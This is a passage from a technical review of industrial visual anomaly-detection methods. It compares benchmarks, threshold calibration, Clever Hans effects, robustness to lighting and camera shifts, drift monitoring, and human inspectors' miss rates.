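Baitieva and colleagues, who work at Valeo and Intel, compared eight one-class methods on eight other datasets. They shrank all images to 256 × 256 pixels without cropping and used the same pretrained network for nearly every method. They fixed the length of training in advance.

Training length can make a large difference to a method's score. On VAD, a dataset of real defects from Valeo, SimpleNet had an AUROC of 0.684 after the usual 160 passes through the training images. When Baitieva and colleagues used a separate set of good and defective images to decide when to stop, training ended after about 12 passes and the AUROC was 0.825. A factory that has only good parts could not choose the stopping point this way.

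Their most practical measure is the share of good parts that the software can clear without human review if it may miss 2% of the defective ones:

| Dataset | Where the defects come from | PatchCore's AUROC | Good parts that PatchCore clears | Good parts that the best method clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPDD (metal parts) | Production | 0.949 | 66.1% | 82.8% |
| BTAD (three industrial products) | Production | 0.955 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
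| VisA (twelve objects) | Laboratory | 0.903 | 56.3% | 67.4% |
| SensumSODF (pills) | Production | 0.932 | 45.0% | 54.7% |
| VIADUCT (twelve industrial parts) | Production, or modelled on it | 0.865 | 49.6% | 53.5% |
| Real-IAD (eight products) | Laboratory | 0.914 | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| MVTec LOCO (five products) | Laboratory | 0.842 | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| VAD (one Valeo product) | Production | 0.880 | 16.5% | 27.6% |

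On Valeo's images, PatchCore has an AUROC of 0.880 but clears only 16.5% of the good parts, so people would still have to inspect the rest. A small group of difficult defects can have this effect. Suppose the software cannot tell 12% of the defective parts from good ones, but scores all the other defective parts as more anomalous than any good part. Its AUROC is then 0.94. To miss only 2% of all defective parts, it has to flag ten of every twelve difficult ones, which means it also flags ten of every twelve good parts and clears only 17%. Something similar may happen on VAD, which includes logical defects.

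The result could be worse in practice, because Baitieva and colleagues used the labelled defects in the test set to find the threshold that misses 2% of them.

No method does best on every benchmark. GLASS, one of the top methods on MVTec AD, has an AUROC of 0.792 on VAD and 0.769 on VIADUCT, well below PatchCore, which is three years older. DRÆM clears 1.8% of the good parts on VAD, whereas random scores would clear 2%. Like GLASS and DRÆM, SimpleNet uses synthetic defects, but it clears the most good parts on VIADUCT. Baitieva and colleagues' conclusion that methods that depend on synthetic defects fail on more complex images is therefore too broad.

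The source of the defects does not explain all the differences either. The best method clears more good parts on MPDD, whose defects come from production, than on VisA, whose defects were made in a laboratory. But MPDD has only 282 defective images of six parts, an average of 47 per part, and some show the same object from different sides. With 47 defective images, a 2% limit on misses allows none, so the result for each part depends on the defective image with the lowest score.

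### Larger images

Baitieva and colleagues repeated the comparison on Real-IAD, BTAD and VAD with images 128, 256 and 512 pixels wide. On Real-IAD, which has many small defects, PatchCore cleared 15.9%, 39.0% and 56.6% of good parts at the three sizes. On VAD, the share rose only from 11.8% to 21.0%. The paper gives PatchCore's average over the three datasets as 60.0% at the largest size, but the individual results it reports average 51.0%.

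Other methods got worse at higher resolution. Reverse distillation cleared 20.1% of good parts on VAD at 256 pixels, but only 8.8% at 512. Baitieva and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network does not process some large defects properly. Each descriptor covers a fixed number of pixels, so at higher resolution it covers a smaller piece of the product. A wide stain can fill that piece and look like an ordinary surface.

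PatchCore also needed so much memory at 512 pixels that the researchers trained it on only a quarter of the images for VAD and for one BTAD product. Its results there might have been better with the full training set.

### Defective parts in the training set

Baitieva and colleagues tested the effect of leaving defective parts in the training data by replacing 4%, 8% or 16% of the good images in the training sets of VAD, SensumSODF and VIADUCT with defective ones.

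PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 0.892 with clean training images to 0.847 when 16% of the training images were defective, and the share of good parts it cleared fell from 37.0% to 26.8%. That share fell less for reverse distillation, from 33.1% to 30.6%, and more for SimpleNet, from 25.7% to 14.0%. InReaCh, which is designed to exclude defective training images automatically, held steady but never cleared more than 19.1% of good parts.

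Few factories would have this much contamination by accident. At a defect rate of 100 ppm, even an unsorted training set would be only 0.01% defective. However, the experiment mixed in defects at random, whereas an inspector who overlooks a faint defect once will probably overlook it again. The defective parts in a real training set may therefore all have the same defect. PatchCore could then accept every later part with that defect, while its average performance over all defects hardly changes.

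With 4% contamination, PatchCore caught 87.1% of defective parts at a false-reject rate of 2%, up from 56.9%, although its AUROC fell to 0.873. These figures are barely consistent, since catching 87.1% at that false-reject rate already implies an AUROC of at least 0.854. The result is hard to explain, and Baitieva and colleagues say it needs further investigation.

### Training with real defects

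Baitieva and colleagues tested DRA and DevNet, two anomaly detectors that learn from both good and defective images, and neither beat the best one-class method on VAD. With 1,000 defective images in training, DRA cleared 21.3% of the good parts and DevNet 12.5%, while the best one-class method, trained without any, cleared 27.6%. On the pill images, DRA learned from 50 defective examples and cleared 26.4%, compared with 45.0% for PatchCore.

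Examples of defects may still be useful. DRA ran with a smaller pretrained network than PatchCore, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the examples. Baitieva and colleagues also note that some of these methods generate artificial defects alongside the real ones, and that the artificial ones may not resemble the test defects.

### One ranking, several detection rates

Benchmarks can also use a threshold that an engineer could have set in advance. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* does this with real production defects photographed by three optical systems. In each run, the detectors learned from 300 good images, and the threshold for the 10% false-reject target was the ninth-highest score among 150 other good images.

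The detector that stores DINOv2 descriptors in a memory bank had a mean AUROC of 0.974 but a mean detection rate of only 70.7%. In three runs on the same 33 images of point defects, it caught 15, 26 and 29 of them. The runs differed only in which defect-free images were used for training and calibration. Many defects must have scored close to the threshold, where a small shift decides whether the line rejects the part.

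EfficientAD had almost the same AUROC with this optical system, 0.978, but it caught 32 of the 33 defects. This result comes from a single run, and the training length was chosen using images from the same system, so it may be optimistic. The AUROCs also cover other types of defect, while the detection rates cover only point defects, which may explain some of the gap between the two measures.

In one of seven runs across the three systems, EfficientAD produced no usable scores because a step that rescales its anomaly map divided by zero. In most programming languages, checking whether an undefined number exceeds a threshold returns "false", so a line programmed to reject only parts above the threshold would pass every part. The paper counts this run as a failure; an average over only the successful runs would hide the problem.

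### Does the heatmap point at the defect?

Many inspection systems display the anomaly map as a heatmap on top of the photograph. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration* tests whether the software has really found a defect when the brightest spot lies on it. The test swaps defect masks, which are the areas that annotators have marked as defective, between images.

1. For each defective image, check whether the software raises an alarm and whether the highest-scoring spots touch the image's own mask.
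2. Keep the heatmap, but replace the mask with one from another defective image, and check again. Repeat this for all the other masks.
3. Compare the two rates. If the heatmap responds to the particular defect in its image, the correct mask should match much more often than the others.

For the DINOv2 detector with an AUROC of 0.974, 97.1% of the alarms on defective images touched the correct mask. Out of all defective images, 68.7% had an alarm that touched the correct mask, but this rate fell only to 68.0% when masks from other images were used instead.

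This can happen if the defects are in nearly the same place in every image, for example because someone cropped the photographs around them. A heatmap that is always brightest in the centre would then match almost every mask. The swap test cannot distinguish such a heatmap from one that finds defects that happen to be in the centre. The heatmaps may be right, but their overlap with the masks is not evidence that they are.

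The correct masks matched clearly more often than the other masks in only one of the nine combinations of detector and optical system tested. That combination used the DINOv2 detector, and its match rates were 38.2% with the correct masks and 12.3% with the others. The results were better on a separate dataset of magnetic tiles, where one detector matched 26.0% of the correct masks and 5.8% of the others, and a second matched 30.1% and 6.9%. Most of the difference remained when the other masks came only from defects of the same type, so heatmaps can contain information about location.

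PatchCore's results with one optical system are more worrying. It raised alarms on 35.0% of the defective images and 6.8% of the good ones, so it responded to some difference between them. But over three runs, only 3 of its 43 alarms on defective images touched the defect. If it responded to something else, such as a difference in background or lighting, it may miss the same defects on a line where that difference is absent.

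### Right for the wrong reason

Researchers call this kind of success a *Clever Hans effect*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) reports the effect in several types of anomaly detector. It attributes the effect more to the structure of the detectors than to the training images, which suggests that collecting more images of good parts would not fix it.

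Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues then traced one example in detail in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). Their main detector, D2Neighbors, scores an image by its pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest good training images. It did surprisingly well on five MVTec AD products, with an average F1 score of 0.92.

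The researchers calculated how much each pixel contributed to the score and separated coarse shapes from fine detail. Much of the score came from the defect itself, but a noticeable part came from unrelated fine detail in the background.

To test the effect of image resizing, the researchers changed only the algorithm that shrinks the photographs. The original algorithm keeps some pixels and discards the rest, which leaves a lot of fine noise. The new one blends neighbouring pixels and gives a cleaner image. With the cleaner images, D2Neighbors missed 26% of the defects instead of 4%, because the noise had been raising the anomaly scores. PatchCore was less sensitive, but its F1 score still fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

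An ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the weakness, because it prepares training and test images the same way. In a factory, a software update could change the algorithm that shrinks the images without anyone on the line noticing.

Kauffmann and colleagues largely prevented the loss by blurring every image before scoring it. PatchCore's F1 score was then 0.97 for the original images and 0.96 for the cleaner ones. But blurring also weakens small defects, and MVTec AD contains very few of them, so a factory that needs to find fine scratches cannot assume that blurring is harmless.

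### Natural defects from many products

Wang and colleagues built the ReinAD dataset from images collected on production lines over several years. It has 87,084 images of 56 products, including 18,513 with naturally occurring defects. In 40% of the defective images, the defect covers less than 0.1% of the picture. Technicians adapted the lighting to the product and the defect, for example by using low-angle light for scratches. Careless photography is therefore unlikely to explain poor results.

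Trained only on normal images, PatchCore reached an AUROC of 0.837 on ReinAD, compared with more than 0.99 on MVTec AD. On ReinAD, it therefore ranked a normal image as more anomalous than a defective one in about one of every six such pairs. DRA and DevNet again did worse, at 0.756 and 0.690, although they also learned from defective images.

With one image of a good part per product, PatchCore scored 0.603 on ReinAD and 0.826 on MVTec AD. Wang and colleagues' own method, which uses defects in other products to learn how to compare a part with a good example, scored 0.712 with one image and 0.738 with four. Vendors who promise that a few good parts are enough should therefore show results on products with small, natural defects.

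### Logical defects

Baitieva and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no freely available model could detect logical defects well enough for production. They had excluded EfficientAD from their comparison because it is patented. A competition a few months later produced much better scores. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports the competition's results on MVTec LOCO, which contains both logical and structural defects. The competing systems received one, two, four or eight images of defect-free examples of each product.

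The winner, FastLogSAD, had an average F1 score of 93.6%, and did nearly as well with one good image (92.9%) as with eight (94.6%). The best entries combined several large pretrained models, including some that find and outline the objects in an image. WinCLIP scored only 78.0%.

These F1 scores look better than they are because most of the test images are defective. A system that flags every image would score about 77%, which implies that 63% of the test set is defective. If the winner caught 93.6% of the defective parts, and 93.6% of the parts it rejected were defective, it would miss 6.4% of the defective parts and reject about 11% of the good ones. The competition also used the labelled defects to choose each threshold.

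Heckler-Kram and colleagues add that the pretrained models' training data may have included the MVTec LOCO images. Nobody outside the companies that built the models can rule this out. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by testing such a system on unpublished photographs of its own products.

### Multimodal models as inspectors

Amazon tested general-purpose vision-language models on damaged goods in its warehouses. *Kaputt* (Höfer, Henning and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which has 238,421 images of 48,376 different items. On this dataset, PatchCore's AUROC was 0.547, barely better than guessing. The task is much harder for PatchCore than inspection in a factory that photographs the same part in the same position, because the warehouse items lie in random positions and there are at most three reference images of each.

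The models that answered from general knowledge did little better:

| Model and year of release | What it received besides the image | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | Two short descriptions | 0.561 | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Instructions and five examples of defects | 0.570 | 0.3% |
| Pixtral-12B (2024) | Instructions | 0.509 | 0.8% |
| Pixtral-12B (2024), after further training | 10,000 training images | 0.514 | 3.6% |

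The test put Claude at a disadvantage. Höfer and colleagues shrank the images it saw from 2,048 to 512 pixels wide and did not show it an undamaged copy of the item. Claude graded damage from 0 to 10, which left few possible thresholds and made it difficult to reach a false-reject rate of exactly 1%. Models have also improved greatly since 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

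An ordinary image classifier did far better after training on roughly 25,000 images of defective items. Its AUROC was 0.943, and it caught 59.4% of the defects at a false-reject rate of 1%. In a separate test where only 1% of the training images were defective, a similar classifier's AUROC was 0.744.

Even the higher score may overstate performance in production. Amazon found its defective items through warehouse staff and a classifier trained on earlier examples, so the test images probably include little damage that both tend to miss.

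## Experiments with changed lighting, cameras and products

Most benchmarks use the same camera and lighting for training and test images. On a production line, months or years may pass between the two, and conditions change. Heckler-Kram and colleagues list ageing lamps, stray light, and changes in focus, camera angle and product position. New suppliers, product variants and worn tools also change the parts themselves. Any of these changes can violate the exchangeability that a calibrated threshold relies on.

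The effect on the two error rates depends on how the change shifts the scores of good and defective parts. The table lists the likely effects, which vary with the product and software.

| Change | Scores of good parts | Scores of defective parts |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps age | Usually rise, because the images no longer match the training images | May rise too, but defects lose contrast in weaker light |
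| The lens gets dirty or loses focus | May rise, or fall if blur smooths the normal texture | Fall for fine defects |
| A worn fixture lets parts sit at an angle | Rise, especially with PaDiM, which compares images position by position | May rise too, unless the defect moves out of view |
| A new supplier's material has a rougher finish | Rise | May hardly change, because the finish hides faint scratches |
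| The line starts making a new variant | Rise wherever the variant looks different | After retraining on both variants, a connector from the wrong one may score low |
| A tool wears | Rise slowly, while the parts still meet the specification | Depend on the new defects, which may look like slightly worn good parts |

If the light on a part falls by half, a scratch that was 100 grey levels darker than the surface is only 50 levels darker. Staff are likely to notice when the scores of good parts rise, because the line rejects more of them, but they have no such warning when the scores of defective parts fall.

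### How a new threshold can hide a problem

Suppose the scores of good parts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of defective parts follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 then rejects 1% of good parts and detects 95% of defective ones.

| Situation | Threshold | False-reject rate | Detection rate |
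|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.33 | 1% | 95% |
| Good parts drift up by 1 | 2.33 | 9% | 95% |
| Staff then raise the threshold by 1 | 3.33 | 1% | 75% |
| Good and defective parts both drift up by 1, and staff raise the threshold by 1 | 3.33 | 1% | 95% |
| Only defective parts drift, down by 1 | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |

When false rejects rise to 9%, staff have good reason to raise the threshold. This brings the false-reject rate back to 1%, but if the scores of defective parts have not changed, five times as many defective parts escape. If 100 parts per million are defective, 25 of them escape instead of 5. The AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.983.

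If the scores of defective parts have also drifted up, the new threshold works as well as the old one did. The scores of good parts are the same whether or not this has happened, so staff cannot use them to tell whether the new threshold is safe.

A dirty lens could produce the result in the last row of the table. The line's reject rate would then fall by only about 20 parts per million, from roughly 10,000 parts per million, which is too small a change for anyone to notice.

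A fixed threshold can fail much more severely than in this example. In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) used distances between DINOv2 descriptors to score photographs of bottles from MVTec AD, and set a threshold that rejected 5% of the good bottles. When Muhamath added random noise to the photographs of good bottles, the same threshold rejected all of them.

### Artificial changes to the same photographs

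The simplest way to measure the effect of a shift is to alter photographs of parts the software has already inspected. The parts and their defects stay the same, so any loss of performance comes from the alterations. Baitieva and colleagues altered the test images from Real-IAD, BTAD and VAD, and left the training images unchanged.

They used seven alterations in three groups:

- **Camera quality:** blur or random noise.
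- **Lighting:** dark shadows, or changes of up to 50% in brightness, contrast and colour saturation.
- **Camera position:** rotation by up to 5 degrees, cropping, or a change of perspective.

Each image received one or two alterations, chosen at random from different groups. The researchers ran the experiment with three random seeds and averaged the results. The developers of MMR, one of the methods tested, designed it to withstand such alterations. It learns to rebuild descriptors of a part from a partly masked image. The last two columns show the share of good parts that each method passes if it may miss 2% of the defective ones.

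| Method | AUROC, original images | AUROC, altered images | Good parts cleared, original | Good parts cleared, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.916 | 0.744 | 40.9% | 14.2% |
| MMR | 0.912 | 0.652 | 44.4% | 17.3% |
| Reverse distillation | 0.907 | 0.486 | 44.7% | 2.0% |
| GLASS | 0.863 | 0.559 | 28.8% | 5.8% |
| SimpleNet | 0.807 | 0.565 | 31.4% | 3.4% |
| DRÆM | 0.776 | 0.524 | 28.2% | 3.4% |

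Reverse distillation almost matched PatchCore on the original images but did no better than random scores on the altered ones. Baitieva and colleagues suspect the cause is the earliest layer of the pretrained network, which reverse distillation uses and PatchCore does not.

The share of good parts that PatchCore cleared also differed widely between datasets, which its average does not show. The share fell from 67.3% to 28.8% on BTAD and from 39.0% to 0.7% on Real-IAD.

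The experiment altered each image differently, which makes its alterations harsher than many real changes. An ageing lamp affects all parts in much the same way, whereas random alterations also spread the scores out. Some may even have made a defect invisible, for example by cropping it out or covering it with a shadow.

In another respect, the experiment is too lenient, because the AUROC and the share of good parts cleared are both calculated as if the threshold could be reset for the altered images. A factory keeps its old threshold until somebody changes it. If every score rose by the same amount, neither measure would change, even if all the good parts now scored above the old threshold.

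### Blades photographed under new conditions

AeBAD-S tests detection methods under real changes in photography. It has 521 training images of good aero-engine blades and 1,639 test images, 490 of good blades and 1,149 of defective ones. Some test images match the training conditions, while the others have a different background, lighting or camera angle.

PatchCore's AUROC is 0.991 on MVTec AD but only 0.710 on AeBAD-S, according to figures that Han, Chu and colleagues (2026) cite in *SPARC*. They warn that this comparison mixes the effect of changed conditions with differences in the products, the defects and their difficulty. Results from Baitieva and colleagues suggest that difficulty accounts for most of the gap. In their test, PatchCore scored 0.719 on blades photographed under the training conditions and averaged 0.703 under changed conditions.

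Other methods' scores fell more, from 0.807 to 0.770 for reverse distillation and from 0.727 to 0.556 for GLASS. PatchCore cleared slightly more of the good blades under the changed conditions (15.2%, compared with 11.7%), so the groups of images probably also differ in difficulty.

*NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for each condition in AeBAD-S. The method's AUROC was 0.906 under the training conditions, 0.956 with a new background, 0.917 with new lighting and 0.860 from a new angle. A new background is unlikely to make defects easier to find, so the higher score again suggests that some groups contain easier images. AeBAD-S therefore cannot be used to measure exactly how much each kind of change affects the AUROC.

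### MVTec AD 2

*MVTec AD 2* better separates the effect of distribution shift from the difficulty of the task, because it shows the same scenes in different light. Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* because the leading methods had come to score nearly the same on older benchmarks. It has more than 8,000 high-resolution images of eight products: cans, fabric, fruit jelly, rice, sheet metal, vials, wall plugs and walnuts. Some products are transparent, reflective or piled on top of each other, and some defects are extremely small.

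The training and validation images show only good parts under regular lighting. There are three test sets:

- The public set has images from every lighting condition, with the defects marked.
- The private set has images under regular lighting.
- The mixed private set shows the same scenes as the private set, but each image uses a lighting condition drawn at random from the four to six available for that product.

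MVTec keeps the answers for the two private sets secret and scores submissions on its own server. In the 2025 competition, each team could submit only twice a week, which made it hard to tune a method to the hidden images.

The competition used a pixel F1 score, which combines the share of defective pixels that the software marks with the share of marked pixels that are defective. Teams had to apply their thresholds before submitting. The table shows scores for some standard methods, the 2025 winner and runner-up, and a 2026 entry.

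| Method | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Reverse distillation | 18.1% | 16.7% | 8% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| MSFlow (a normalizing flow) | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| RoBiS (second in 2025) | 51.0% | 46.5% | 9% |
| ISVL (first in 2025) | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperADD (2026) | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

The relative loss is the drop in score divided by the score under regular lighting. Heckler-Kram and colleagues adapted this measure from RobustAD, another recent benchmark for changes in real-world conditions.

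Both lighting columns cover the same scenes, so the difference between them measures the effect of the lighting shift. PatchCore finds almost nothing even in regular light, so its small loss does not show robustness. EfficientAD and MSFlow lose about half of their regular-light performance. The best entries lose much less, but they score below 60% even in regular light, so the difficulty of the defects is a bigger problem for them than the lighting.

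Liang and Osorio Rivera measured a similar effect for INP-Former using AU-PRO, a score for how well the anomaly map covers each defect while limiting false alarms on normal pixels. With the default six prototypes, the score fell from 34.5% in regular light to 28.5% in mixed light. With a single prototype, it started higher and fell less, from 37.1% to 34.0%.

None of these scores measures the share of defective parts that a method detects. A method can score well by outlining large defects accurately while missing tiny ones, because large defects contain most of the defective pixels.

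### What the 2026 entry added

The 2025 winners often used different settings for each product. The 2026 rules required the same design and settings for all eight, which is closer to what a factory with many variants needs.

*SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) uses a memory bank with descriptors from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. It cuts each image into overlapping tiles so that the result depends less on where objects such as rice grains or walnuts lie. It also multiplies the pixel values of the standardised training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2, so that the memory bank includes good parts in brighter and dimmer light.

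To set the threshold, they keep an eighth of the good training images out of the memory bank. They take the 95th percentile of the values in these images' anomaly maps and multiply it by a constant. They report that constants between 1.3 and 1.5 worked well. The constant is not calculated from good parts, so the threshold does not guarantee either error rate.

Under mixed lighting, the score fell by an average of three percentage points, and two products accounted for almost four fifths of the total loss. Detection failed on cans, where the score fell from 11.6% to 0.4%. On wall plugs, it fell from 26.4% to 18.4%. For rice, sheet metal, fruit jelly and vials, the score changed by less than one point.

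SuperADD often missed broken pieces of wall plugs, thin scratches on metal and a single hair in fruit jelly. It also had trouble with an empty vial. A manufacturer of food or medicine would want to prevent such failures regardless of the average score.

Training on brighter and dimmer images can also make a detector miss some defects. For example, a dark stain may match a good surface photographed in dim light. Roming and colleagues do not give a separate detection rate for such defects.

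### Filtering out the effect of lighting

NFAD, the method of Cao and colleagues, tries to remove the effect of lighting from the descriptors instead of adding examples of it to the training set. It works in four steps:

1. Alter the brightness, contrast, colour temperature or shading of a good image, or replace its background.
2. Subtract the original descriptors from the altered ones. The part itself is the same in both images, so the difference shows how the alteration moves the descriptors.
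3. Find the 16 directions that account for most of this movement for lighting, and another 16 for backgrounds.
4. When inspecting a new part, ignore differences between the teacher's and the student's descriptors along these 32 directions.

If the columns of the matrix *V* are the 32 directions and *r* is the difference between teacher and student, the method replaces *r* with *r* − *VV*ᵀ*r*.

Ignoring the parts of a descriptor that change with lighting can prevent false alarms, but it can also hide defects. Suppose a descriptor has two numbers, and a change in lighting affects only the first. A good patch is at (0,0) in regular light and at (3,0) in brighter light. If the software ignores the first number, the patch scores 0 in both cases, and the false alarm disappears. A scratch at (2,2) still scores 2, down from 2.83. But a stain at (3,0) also scores 0, because its descriptor is identical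 to that of the good patch in brighter light.

Cao and colleagues checked how far real defects overlap with the directions that the filter removes. On AeBAD-S, the 32 directions contained about 42% of the squared length of *r* for both good and defective patches, whereas random directions would have contained about 4%. The 32 directions also contained 58% of the difference between the average defective patch and the average good one, so the filter removes a large part of what distinguishes a defect.

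It still helps because it shrinks the differences for good and defective patches by about the same proportion. Cao and colleagues found that the ratio between the two changed by less than 5%. But this is an average, and a factory may have a type of defect that lies almost entirely in the removed directions, like the stain in the example.

On AeBAD-S, NFAD reached an AUROC of 0.910, compared with 0.846 for MMR, the best of the other methods tested. The same detector without the filter scored 0.867, so the filter accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. On images without an intended shift, the filter made little difference, raising the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.990 on MVTec AD. The method did worst with new camera angles, which the altered training images do not include.

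### Adjusting the detector with eight good parts

SPARC, the method of Han and colleagues, uses up to eight good parts from the new batch. At each position in the image, it finds the directions in which their descriptors differ from one another. Eight descriptors give at most seven independent directions. SPARC ignores these directions both in new parts and in the stored descriptors of the training parts.

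This raised the average AUROC of seven detectors by 13.8 percentage points on AeBAD-S and MVTec AD 2. PatchCore improved from 0.687 to 0.836 on MVTec AD 2, but only from 0.641 to 0.663 on AeBAD-S. On two datasets without an intended shift, the changes were small and sometimes negative.

In a separate comparison with three detectors, SPARC added 12.9 points. Older methods that adjust overall statistics added less than two points with the same eight images, so the extra images alone do not explain the gain.

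The main test may still be too favourable, because the eight images used for the adjustment came from the test set, where other photographs can show the same physical scene. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test without any photographs of those scenes. The gains were smaller, but most detectors still improved.

SPARC assumes that differences between the eight good parts do not matter. If one of them has an unnoticed scratch, the software may learn to ignore similar scratches at that position. Han and colleagues replaced some of the eight with defective parts. With three defective parts, the average AUROC was still higher than without SPARC. However, fewer than three were enough to make the software worse at locating defects, and an average over all defects could hide a complete failure to detect the type present among the eight.

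The method also does not correct a change that is the same in all eight images, because it detects only differences between them. If a lamp has dimmed equally for every part, the offset stays in the scores. Han and colleagues acknowledge that SPARC can remove normal variation or signs of a defect, and that parts must lie in the same position in each image.

Eight parts are also too few to reset the threshold. A threshold set from eight parts cannot guarantee a false-reject rate below 1/9, or about 11%, even on average, and these eight have already been used to adjust the detector. The factory therefore still needs new parts for calibration.

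### Separating broad changes from local ones

Muhamath's method, ShiftSplit-AD, needs no parts from the new batch. It relies on the assumption that a change in lighting tends to affect the whole image, whereas a defect affects only a few patches. The software subtracts from each patch's descriptor the nearest stored one, then separates the differences into a pattern shared by many patches and a remainder concentrated in a few. The score is the average of the five highest patch scores, calculated from the remainder alone.

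On AeBAD-S, this raised the AUROC from 0.678 to 0.729, but the result depended on the type of defect:

| Defect type | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.536 | 0.661 |
| Fracture | 0.591 | 0.711 |
| Groove | 0.633 | 0.738 |
| Breakdown | 0.889 | 0.780 |

The software became better at detecting the three types of defect that had been hardest to detect, but worse at detecting breakdown defects, which had been the easiest. Although the average improved, a factory whose dangerous defects resembled breakdown defects would be less safe with the method.

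On the noisy bottle images, ShiftSplit-AD rejected one of the 20 good test bottles (5%), whereas the original threshold had rejected all of them. Muhamath also used the bottle images to choose the method's settings, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform on other products. On four other MVTec AD products, the method reduced the AUROC for unaltered images from 0.989 to 0.913.

Muhamath concludes that broad patterns cannot all be treated as changes in lighting, because defects produce them too. A discoloured surface covers many patches, while the glare from a misplaced lamp may cover only a few. Muhamath therefore advises against using the remainder alone as the default score.

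### Tracking scores and images

A factory also needs to notice when conditions change. Baitieva and colleagues suggest that most anomaly detectors could detect such changes, since they react strongly to unfamiliar images.

Scores are easy to track because the software already calculates them. In the worked example, the average score of 100 good parts has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a drift of 1 would stand out at once. Real batches vary more than this calculation assumes, so the factory should set its alarm limits from data covering many batches. It should also compare new scores with a fixed reference period, because a slow drift may never trigger an alarm if each week is compared only with the week before.

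Tracking anomaly scores cannot reveal that defects have become harder to detect. Suppose the average score of defective parts falls from 4 to 3, and 100 parts per million are defective. The average score of a million parts would fall by 0.0001, while chance alone typically changes it by 0.001. The share of defective parts that escape would rise from 5% to a quarter without any visible change in the scores.

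A factory can also track the brightness and sharpness of its images and the position of the part in them. Photographing a fixed test pattern at the start of each shift makes small changes in the camera or lamps easier to see, because the pattern does not vary as parts do. A drop in sharpness could reveal the dirty lens that did not show up in the anomaly scores of good parts.

These measurements miss changes outside the camera and lighting, such as a new type of defect. They can also miss a software update that changes how photographs are shrunk. In experiments by Kauffmann and colleagues, such a change made one detector miss many more defects. A factory that measures sharpness only in the full-size photograph would not notice this change, so the factory should also check the image that reaches the detector.

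### Running known defective parts through the line

Running known defective parts through the line tests the detection rate more directly. Suppose staff run ten of them once per shift, and the detection rate has fallen from 95% to 75%. If each part behaved like a new random defect, the line would miss at least one of the ten 94% of the time. But it would also miss at least one 40% of the time if the detection rate were still 95%. Raising an alarm only after three or more misses in a test reduces these false alarms to about 1%, but then each test has only a 47% chance of detecting the drop.

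Recording each part's score works better than counting misses, because staff can compare the score with the same part's earlier scores. If repeated scores of a part have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average score of ten parts has a standard deviation of about 0.1. A fall of 1 in that average would then be obvious, even if the line still rejected all ten. Staff should also record how far each score lies above the threshold, since raising the threshold has the same effect on detection as lowering the scores.

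The set of test parts should include defects that the software only just detects, because a deep crack with a score of 8 will stay above the threshold long after the line has begun to miss faint ones. Handling also leaves dirt and new scratches on the parts, which can raise their scores and hide a loss of sensitivity. Staff have to replace the parts from time to time and make sure that none of them goes to a customer.

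A well-chosen test set cannot show whether the software detects a type of defect that is not in the set. The tests can also miss a lamp that flickers for an hour between two of them. If a test fails, every part made since the last successful test is suspect, which is about 3,300 parts at 10,000 parts a day and one test every eight hours. A manufacturer of safety-relevant products could hold parts until the next test succeeds to avoid having to recall them.

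Inspecting a random sample of accepted parts by another method, such as X-ray, can reveal types of defect that nobody anticipated, but it works poorly when defects are rare. If 25 in every million accepted parts are defective, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 2.5% chance of containing any.

### Recalibrating without losing detection

After a lasting change, a factory may need new calibration parts and a new threshold. To claim with 95% confidence that it falsely rejects at most 1% of good parts, it again needs at least 299 independent good parts. Someone has to check these against the specification, preferably without relying on the inspection software. If slightly defective parts from a worn tool enter the calibration set, the new threshold may accept parts with the same defect.

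Several small threshold increases can do as much harm as one large one. Consider a case where the anomaly scores of good parts rise by 0.25 four times, those of defective parts stay the same, and staff raise the threshold by 0.25 each time. Each increase returns the false-reject rate to 1%, but the detection rate falls from 95% to 92%, 88%, 82% and finally 75%. A system that automatically recalibrates on recently accepted parts could cause the same decline without anyone deciding to let more defective parts through.

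Staff should run known defective parts after every change to the threshold, the memory bank or the image processing, and compare the detection rate with the original rate, not the most recent one. These parts must represent current production, because parts collected before a change of supplier cannot show whether the new material hides scratches. If an old lamp or a dirty lens has caused the scores to drift, replacing the lamp or cleaning the lens is safer than raising the threshold, because it can restore the original scores of both good and defective parts.

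## Studies of inspection in working factories

A factory considering inspection software usually has human inspectors already, so it needs to know how many defects they miss. Schoonard, Gould and Miller (1973), in *Studies of Visual Inspection*, tested nine experienced inspectors of integrated-circuit chips. The inspectors examined the chips through a microscope at their normal speed, a few seconds per chip, and made 7,128 decisions. All the chips worked electrically, but about 18% had a visible flaw that called for rejection. The inspectors missed 23% of the flawed chips and rejected 2% of the good ones.

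The share they missed depended heavily on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Too little clearance at the edge of the chip | 6% |
| Mechanical damage | 19% |
| Solder bump missing, too small or in the wrong place | 24% |
| Flaw in the coating | 40% |
| Two features touching, or a feature too narrow | 56% |

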